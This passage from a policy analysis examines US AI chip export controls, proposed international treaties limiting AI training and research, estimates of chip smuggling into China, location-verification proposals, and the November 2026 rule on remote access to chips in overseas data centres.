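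Better methods would undo this, so the treaty also restricts research. Even if methods improved at the slow rate of threefold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall 81-fold in four years, and the same 16 chips could then train an equally capable model in about three weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If progress continued long enough, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

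The research ban would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable and work that makes cheating easier, such as ways to train one model across many small sites. Research on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Where negotiators draw this line matters a great deal, and Scher's later paper on enforcement does not settle it.

Countries that joined the agreement would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from those that did not. They could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, if necessary, disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

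Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes a treaty, with export controls against countries that don't join. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would agree limits on computation with the member countries, and AI hardware would report its use directly to the agency. Improving methods would weaken limits based on computation alone, so the agency would have to keep lowering the limits.

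### What an enforcer would have to see

| Restriction | What the enforcer must know | Likely sources | Hardest thing to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule quotas | How many chips each country has and who uses them | Licence applications, purchase orders, buyers' certificates | Resale or rental after delivery |
| Diffusion Rule control on weights | Where every copy of a model is | Developers' security records | A stolen copy |
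| Hawley bill | Who works with whom, and what they tell each other | Emails, travel, grants, joint papers | Private conversations |
| Treaty limits on training | Where nearly all AI chips are and what they are doing | Factory records, inspectors, devices on chips | Secret data centres |
| Treaty limits on research | What researchers and AI systems are working on | Interviews, whistleblowers, code reviews | Small experiments |

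Chips are the easiest of these to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking them from the factory rather than searching for hidden data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the more technical methods need years of development. One promising method limits how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Export controls would make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to cooperate.

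Research is much harder to observe. Scher cites a finding that developers needed less than the computing power of eight H100s for about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want a large cluster. If inspectors reviewed the training code on all the large clusters, they might notice an unpublished method.

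Monitoring is also easier because few people can do frontier research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands could contribute, few enough to interview regularly. Rewards might persuade some of them to report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. This advantage would disappear if AI systems took over the research, because a secret data centre would then need few people who could report it. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the same monitoring for political repression.

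### The argument from delay

Supporters of broad restrictions often accept critics' objection that smuggling, theft and independent discovery will eventually defeat them, but argue that delay is still useful. BIS expected foreign developers to keep producing more powerful models, so it did not try to control models behind the frontier. It wanted each new generation to spread in stages, to give governments time to understand the risks and developers time to add safeguards.

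The value of a delay depends on the motive. A country that wants to stay ahead may be satisfied if its rival is always a year behind. A government worried about weapons benefits from a year's delay if people use the time to fix software or prepare medical defences, but the delay ends for everyone once somebody publishes the model's weights. People who want to slow AI everywhere gain little from a delay in one country. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

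The length of the delay is also very uncertain. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power but can use every new method. If methods improve threefold a year, the rival needs about two years to match what the leader can do today. If they improve 60-fold, the highest estimate in *The Closing Window*, it needs about seven months. Restricting research could lengthen the delay by slowing improvement in methods. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Keeping existing methods secret would add less delay, since Scher expects the open-source community to be perhaps only several months behind.

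## The case for keeping AI trade and research open

People who want to keep AI open usually accept that a restriction can delay a rival, but doubt that the delay does more good than harm. Chip companies fear losing customers who would otherwise build on their products. Scientists fear that restrictions will slow research at home. Some writers on technology policy think a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first. These arguments rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

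### Selling chips to keep rivals dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling AI chips abroad. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang argued that the United States does best when the world's AI runs on American technology. Huang was not arguing for unlimited trade, and also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

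The argument depends on software. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA platform to write for its chips, and moving their work to another maker's chips takes time and money. Huang told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's. China also publishes more open models than any other country, and Huang expects those models to reach India, Africa and the Middle East already tuned for Chinese hardware, which would give buyers there a reason to choose it. He has called it "a mistake" not to have Chinese researchers build on American technology (Fortune, 2025).

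Flynn also wanted China to depend on foreign chips, but as leverage. Huang wants developers to keep using those chips, and they will do so only while the supply seems safe. A government that threatens to cut off the supply gives them a reason to switch.

US officials have adopted part of the commercial argument. Alvarez & Marsal (2025), a consultancy, describes a July 2025 executive order that promotes exports of "full-stack" American AI technology while keeping controls against adversaries. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) repeats the aim of spreading American technology and standards, but also calls export controls a strategic instrument. Huang goes further and wants to compete for customers in China.

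Sales also pay for research. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in The Cairo Review, estimates that disruption would cost chip and equipment companies hundreds of billions of dollars and shrink their research budgets over the following decade. The loss depends partly on whether the companies have other buyers. Huang and the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, also discussed shortages of factory capacity and memory. While those shortages last, Nvidia may be able to sell elsewhere much of what it cannot sell to China.

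Patel's main objection was that buyers can end their dependence. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, yet Chinese electric cars and phones now dominate there. Anthropic already runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang replied that changing a computing platform is much harder than changing a brand of car, and cited the long-lived x86 and Arm chip designs. Both may be right about different customers. A large laboratory can pay engineers to move its software, while a small company will probably use whatever works without modification. Dependence is therefore weakest among the big Chinese laboratories that most concern the US government.

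The Chinese government can also directly discourage dependence on American chips. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that after Washington approved limited sales of the H200, Beijing urged Chinese laboratories not to buy it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get. Huang blames the controls for speeding up China's chip industry, and they may well have made Beijing warier of American suppliers. But China had its own processors before the controls, so open trade would probably have slowed the switch to domestic chips without preventing it.

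Huang's case also contains a tension. He said that China already has enough computing power to build dangerous models, but also that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better. Patel answered that better chips mean more computing power, and that any extra helps. When pressed, Huang accepted that sales would give China more computing power, but argued that the benefits to American industry were worth it.

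### Open research and the Corson report

The scientific argument for openness is separate from the commercial one. In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to improve its weapons, and some wanted tighter controls on what scientists could tell foreigners. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies published the panel's findings, known as the Corson report, as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

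The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology and had given some of its exchange visitors intelligence assignments. But very little of the technology had leaked through universities or open publication, and the panel seriously doubted that the Soviets could soon turn what they learned there into military strength. Controls would slow American science, because researchers build on one another's findings and check them for mistakes, and would hurt the training of students, who learn by taking part in research. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning that the country should rely on making discoveries faster than its rivals.

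It did not want everything open. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
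- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some research might meet all four criteria without needing classification, such as university work on integrated circuits that led directly into manufacturing. The panel accepted limited agreements for these cases. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on projects it funded, and could take 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel did not want officials to use export controls for this purpose.

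President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), made the rule simpler. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production. The results of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the work, and it had to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. Researchers could therefore usually know at the start whether they would be free to publish.

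The directive also allowed restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can override the general rule. Senator Hawley's bill would have done so for work with Chinese institutions. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

NSDD-189 is still in force, and the government reaffirmed it in 2001 and 2010, according to COGR, an association of research universities. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that the export rules follow the same principle. They exempt technology that comes from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions on it, even when they work with citizens of countries that worry the US government. JASON, a panel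 of scientists that advises the government, also supported the principle in 2024, as Taylor (2024) reports in *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls*. The panel advised the National Science Foundation to judge projects one at a time. Axios' *A new world for science research security* (2024) lists the criteria as a project's possible uses, the maturity of the technology and any "direct and predictable" effect on national security.

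The government has instead tightened the conditions on funding and partners. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 required researchers with significant influence over federally supported work to disclose foreign ties. The White House strategy of August 2026 describes American research as open but includes plans to deny fundamental research funding to "high-risk entities", including companies on a list of Chinese military companies. The Department of War is developing automated vetting and continuous monitoring to detect foreign influence on research it funds. A bill that Mayer Brown describes would bar federal funding for joint fundamental research with any Chinese university that does defence work. Scientists could still publish their results under these measures, but the protection that NSDD-189 also gives to the "conduct" of research is shrinking.

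Critics of openness reasonably object that fundamental research and product work are hard to separate in AI. A company can put a new training method into a product soon after its researchers test it, and the paper and the product may share much of the same code. That makes it hard to apply the distinction in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies*, which describes development projects as closer to commercial use and more likely to face export controls. The Corson panel's doubts about the Soviet Union also apply poorly to China, whose large AI companies can put a published method to use quickly.

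The panel's conditions still favour openness for most university research on AI. Restriction is justified only if all four hold, and the last often fails because Chinese researchers also publish important work and the United States is seldom the only source. A method known only to a few American companies might meet all four, but NSDD-189 does not protect such private research.

Reviewing projects individually would not catch every important discovery. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on language translation, so a reviewer could hardly have predicted the transformer's military effects.

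### Using AI widely instead of getting there first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws on economic history in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* to argue that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across manufacturing. It had a wide base of mechanical engineers who could use the new methods.

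Graylin and Rosenwasser apply similar reasoning to AI, which they compare to electricity. They expect national success to depend on how widely and safely industry uses AI. In their view, the June 2026 order to Anthropic hurt adoption because foreign customers learned that they could lose access to American models overnight. They would keep the models open to the world and regulate them at home. They also point out that China leads in batteries, power generation and industrial robots, which help a country use AI and which US export controls do not cover.

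The Cairo Review essay criticises the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can roughly match people across most mental work) will gain a decisive advantage. Leaders who believe this may consider attacking a rival's data centres before the rival succeeds, and China may become more willing to act against Taiwan. The essay adds that controls make it harder to agree safety rules with China, and that no worldwide system can work without China's agreement. Huang also wants American and Chinese researchers to discuss what people should not use AI for.

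People who agree that wide use of AI matters can still disagree about policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that wide use matters and that chips will not be a permanent chokepoint. Yet it recommends more layers of restriction, with limits on training compute, on the questions users can ask models and on who can reach them through the cloud. Someone persuaded by Ding's history could also still support chip controls, because a chip shortage can limit wide use too, and Patel observed that a million automated hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand.

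AI may also differ from electricity because it can help researchers build better AI. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If some measure of their systems' ability doubles every year, the leader's systems score about 1.4 times as high. If AI speeds up research until that measure doubles every month, the same six-month gap means they score 64 times as high. Ding's examples unfolded over decades, which gave followers time to adopt what others had invented. Followers in AI might not have that time, although the leader's advantage would matter less if they could copy its models or if a shortage of chips slowed everyone down.

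Being first can help even without such an acceleration. Patel's example was Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws. Because an American company built it first, that company could give other American companies about a month to fix their systems before a general release. Huang agreed that the United States should be ahead, but thought it could stay ahead while selling to China.

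### China's objection and its own restrictions

The Chinese government opposes US controls but does not consistently support openness. The November 2026 rule on remote access also required licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because US officials saw a high risk of diversion there. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo accused the US government of stretching national security and interfering in trade and scientific cooperation between China and other countries. The Dutch government has made a similar objection to the MATCH Act.

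China restricts trade when that suits its own aims. By May 2025 it had answered US controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earth products, according to The Cairo Review essay. Beijing also steered demand towards Chinese chipmakers by discouraging purchases of the H200. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering an AI service to the Chinese public. This lets the state decide which models people may use.

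### The facts in dispute

The three camps disagree about enforcement. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He added in a written statement that no company could stop this alone. Supporters of component controls think better tracking can keep the losses small. Those who want broad restrictions would also close off renting, while Chatham House believes the grey market is growing faster than governments can respond.

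The camps also disagree about how quickly China can replace foreign chips. Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Huang, who has sales at stake, answered that Huawei ships millions of chips and that plentiful electricity lets Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Controls could preserve a large American advantage for years if Patel's figure is right, but if Huang is right, they may shut American companies out of a market and gain little time.

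Analysts also disagree about whether a government can withhold a model that companies sell over the internet. Chatham House thinks providers can check customers and limit their use. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect users to turn to open-weight models, in which case the restriction works only while the closed model is clearly better.

The harm from isolation is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count the discoveries that researchers would have made together. The Corson panel expected secrecy to slow American science. If the slowdown is large, even a well-enforced restriction could leave the country weaker, so those who want to keep an American lead must show that it is small. People who want to slow AI everywhere might accept that the slowdown is large and welcome it.

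## Whether restricted chips can be kept from buyers and renters

Restricted chips reach Chinese users by two routes. Smugglers move some into China. Others stay in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, where Chinese companies rent them over the internet, which was legal until November 2026. To stop the smuggling, investigators have to find it. The government could end legal renting by changing a rule, but it then has to find out who a data centre's customers really are.

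### How many chips reach China

Criminal cases give the firmest evidence, though they cover only the shipments that investigators noticed. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people in Florida over exports of Nvidia chips, including about 400 older A100s that it said had reached China. A month later it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker, alleging that they had sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia and that many of the servers went on to China.

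Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

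The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip supply chains and sells the data. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The figure appears to be a running total, so it can't be compared directly with an estimate for 2024 alone.

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on how much power each chip uses. Sastry and colleagues put the power for 20,000 H100s at 25 megawatts before cooling, which is 1.25 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and network. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use more power. At 2 kilowatts each, only 750,000 could run, but each has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so together they would match about 1.7 million H100s.

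Part of the firm's evidence is public trade data. The servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times those Taiwan reports shipping to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and an import from Taiwan in China's. But ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, fall under the same customs code, so the mismatch alone is weak evidence that restricted chips are reaching China.

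Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers, and the average jumped in 2026. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year from such records.

The prices are good evidence that many of these machines contain AI chips, but weaker evidence that all of the shipments were illegal. Washington had approved some sales of the H200 to China by then, and a licensed server would look much the same in customs data. The public records also account for only part of the total. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. On the power assumptions above, those chips would use about 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts, less than a third of the firm's figure. Shipments from earlier years may account for some of the rest. The firm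 believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but it reserves much of its evidence for paying subscribers, and a striking total helps it sell subscriptions.

Even the lower estimates are large compared with China's other supplies. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, so a million of them would equal about 150,000 H100s, though this understates their value for running models because the H20 has plenty of fast memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule opened a legal route for stronger chips, but Beijing has discouraged companies from using it. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, which would equal roughly 450,000 H100s. The think tank's middle estimate for 2024 equals about a third of that planned output, and the SemiAnalysis total equals more than two and a half years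 of it.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that chip smuggling happens when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His written statement gave no number, so the admission does not support one estimate of its scale over another. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. Some lawmakers accused him of lying about the company's China sales, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

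Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Huang told the committee he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese technology companies, which was lawful. An outsider who knows only that Megaspeed bought the chips and had Chinese customers cannot tell whether those customers used the chips in Malaysia or received them in China.

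### Tracking a chip after the sale

A seller's liability under export law depends mainly on what it knew when it shipped the goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided the facts. Before shipping, a careful seller can check who owns the customer and whether the customer's data centre exists and has enough electricity for the order. The seller learns much less after delivery, when it may hear from the customer about repairs or software but has no general right to enter the building. BIS can ask to inspect the chips, but inspections abroad require the host government's cooperation.

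Huang said in his statement that Nvidia has added a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a software tool called Fleet Intelligence, which is supposed to help detect smuggling.

Some members of Congress want a stronger check, called location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, while the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The time then limits how far away the chip can be:

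maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's signed reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, even if it signed instantly. To allow for the fastest possible link, an inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, and get a limit of 750 kilometres. Either limit rules out China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

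Network delays can make a chip look farther from a server than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is close to the server, but a slow reply could be due to delays rather than the chip being in China. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location. Precision matters most near a border. A server in Hanoi, about 150 kilometres from China, would have to distinguish between replies that differ by only a millisecond or two.

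A chip may also not respond at all, because its owner has switched it off or keeps its network off the internet for security. A missing response is therefore a good reason to send an inspector, but not proof of a crime. Older chips would probably need new software before the method could work on them, and smugglers have no reason to install it. The method also depends on the key staying secret.

Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using the chip. If a company in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, the check would only confirm that the chip is at its declared location. The security processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could provide some evidence about use, but they would need new hardware and international inspections.

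The proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to adopt some way of checking a chip's location. It would accept inspections, companies' own statements or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods differ greatly in strength, since a company's own statement is worth little if that company is diverting the chips.

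The Commerce Department would choose among them. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The checks must be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable" and use techniques feasible on the day of enactment. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text specifies "periodic" inspections, when only random or very short-notice ones would catch a buyer who can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, although that wording would not stop the department from choosing random dates.

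Building in the tracking is less of an obstacle for chipmakers than their trade association suggested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about it, as Newsroom America reports. The physics is simple in any case, and the harder questions are who runs the trusted servers, what happens when a chip doesn't reply, and how many inspectors can follow up.

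The bill was close to passing in early December. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later the House version contained the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, the last of which would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on course to pass them within days. If it does, the location requirement could still come as late as December 2027.

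### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply when controlled goods, software or technology move to a foreign country or person. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS likewise considered that no export occurred when a foreign user ran software on an American server, provided the user could not download it and received no code, software key or controlled technology.

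That interpretation made sense when governments worried mainly about a rival taking a machine apart or putting it in a weapon. It makes less sense for AI, where the value is in the computing power. A company that trains a model on rented chips can take the model with it when the rental ends.

Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented the capacity to big Chinese companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Some dispute remains over how much of this renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the November 2026 rule's assertions about earlier data centres with Chinese customers "significant but contestable".

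### The November 2026 rule

BIS published its remote-access rule on 19 November 2026. The rule controls the supply of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to certain customers, and it separately requires licences for chips going to five countries. It does not classify renting out a chip as an export.

| | Remote access | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
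| Who must apply | The exporter or later supplier, or the data centre's owner or operator if it starts serving such customers afterwards | The exporter or later supplier |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies | Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier files reports |
| First deadline | 17 February 2027 for data centres already serving such customers | 19 November 2026 |

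BIS will review applications under the remote-access control case by case, so it could approve some rentals. An operator that already serves Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule also gives some shipments already on their way a 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster.

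The threshold of about 760 H100s applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data as a unified whole. US rules often exempt foreign products that contain a small proportion of American content, but a server assembled abroad remains controlled if it contains a covered American chip.

Press accounts differ on where the remote-access control applies. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data centre in Norway or Malaysia would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. Johnson instead describes it as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. Johnson also says companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to obtain licences, but the rule gives that period to data centres already serving the customers in question. A TechSpot subheading refers to blocking remote access "in five countries", although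 the article explains that the rule reaches further. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) matches the rule's text on all these points.

American companies are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries, but not from the control on remote access. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can import chips without a licence if the supplier files its reports, but it may not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

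A cloud provider can easily see how much a customer rents. At $2 an hour for each chip, a customer using 760 H100s would pay about $1.1 million a month, and few providers would overlook an account of that size. Finding out who owns the customer may be much harder. BIS requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, so a provider that accepts a company's registration papers without asking about its owners could break the rule even if the customer does little to deceive it.

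The recommender exemption also requires the provider to know what the chips are doing. Online shops and social media companies use AI chips to choose which products or videos to show people, but the same chips can train a language model the following week. Providers don't normally inspect their customers' programs, and many customers would refuse to let them, so providers will often have to rely on the customer's word or on broad patterns of use.

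In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and meant the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. TechSpot reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also accused Commerce of obstructing action on Megaspeed. The dispute matters for enforcement because BIS, which is part of Commerce, now has to process the licences and investigate violations of a rule that the department may not have wanted.

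BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, wider licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put uncooperative companies on the Entity List. These strong threats give a government with a growing data-centre industry a reason to check tenants itself, which would help more than BIS's own inspectors could. But other governments can guess that carrying out the threats against a large trading partner would also hurt the United States.

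### Early effects and remaining gaps

The rule disrupted the market in Southeast Asia within two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects.

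These are second-hand reports about the first days of a new rule, when companies may have stopped everything while their lawyers reviewed it. Some shipments will presumably resume under licence. Still, the reaction suggests that large-scale renting is easier to disrupt than smuggling, because a data centre has landlords, lenders and equipment suppliers, most of whom want to stay on good terms with the US government.

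One of the largest remaining gaps is inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Chips that never leave the country are not exports, so the export rule does not cover them, even though a Chinese user gets the same computing power as from a data centre in Malaysia. Under American law, the government can demand records or search a building without asking another government, but it first needs a rule that makes the renting unlawful or requires the provider to report it.

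The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the 2018 export control law to remote access. BIS could then control remote access directly, instead of through the supply of chips to a data centre. The act was not among the three chip bills in the House's defence bill on 8 December, but Nanos and colleagues expect it to follow.

A limit of 760 H100s blocks the largest training runs but allows a good deal of research and everyday use. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for an advanced model. But they could perform the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations that went into DeepSeek's R1 in about five months, or run perhaps 20 copies of a large model if each copy takes a few dozen chips. A customer could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres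 without bringing any of them over the limit. Splitting the work this way makes large training runs slower and more awkward, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it matters much less for answering users' questions.

BIS also meant the rule to stop Chinese companies from having their own AI chips made abroad by describing them as something else. Contract factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless they had evidence otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer or its parent company is in a country to which exporting such chips requires a licence.

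### How much leakage a control can tolerate

A control can still be useful when some chips leak, because smuggled chips cost more and are less dependable than chips bought openly. The buyer has to pay smugglers for their risk, may get no warranty or repairs, and cannot be sure that the next shipment will arrive. If smuggling adds half to the price, a fixed budget buys a third fewer chips. A company planning a cluster of 100,000 chips also needs them at about the same time and in the same place, which is harder to arrange through smugglers than a series of small purchases.

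Leakage also shortens the delay. On the earlier arithmetic, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs about two years to catch up with what the leader can do today, if methods improve threefold a year. If China is that rival, and smuggling and renting double its computing power, the delay falls to about 1.5 years. Doubling always has the same effect, whatever the starting point:

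time saved = log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months

If methods improved 60-fold a year, leakage would shorten a delay of about seven months by only about two. On these assumptions, a government that wants to stay ahead would keep most of its lead despite the leakage. Actual delays could be longer if Chinese developers cannot gather their chips in large clusters, or shorter if they use them more efficiently.

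The same leakage is far more serious for a government that wants to deny China a particular ability. One per cent of the SemiAnalysis total would be 12,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about eight months if they were in one cluster. Even if the true total is a tenth as large, it is more than enough for a military or intelligence agency to run many copies of the best model it can obtain. Better inspections could reduce the flow, but they would have to stop nearly all of it to prevent this.

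Chip totals alone are not enough to decide between stopping smuggling and stopping renting, because rented chips are easier to control. A smuggled chip may work for years beyond the reach of the United States, while a rented chip stays with a provider that a government can order to end the contract. The November rule may push some Chinese customers from renting to smuggling, and the United States would then lose the chance to monitor their use and cut it off later. That risk is worth taking if the customers would otherwise use rented chips to train models that they can keep. It is harder to justify for ordinary commercial use, where the customer needs the chips every day and loses the service as soon as the provider disconnects it.

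## How fast a country cut off from chips catches up

Dwarkesh Patel, speaking to Jensen Huang, put China's production of AI computing power at a tenth of American output, and recent estimates are well below that. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about three to ten months. Either a chip shortage delays a country less than the production gap would imply, or the shortage has not yet had its full effect.

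### Chinese chips in 2026

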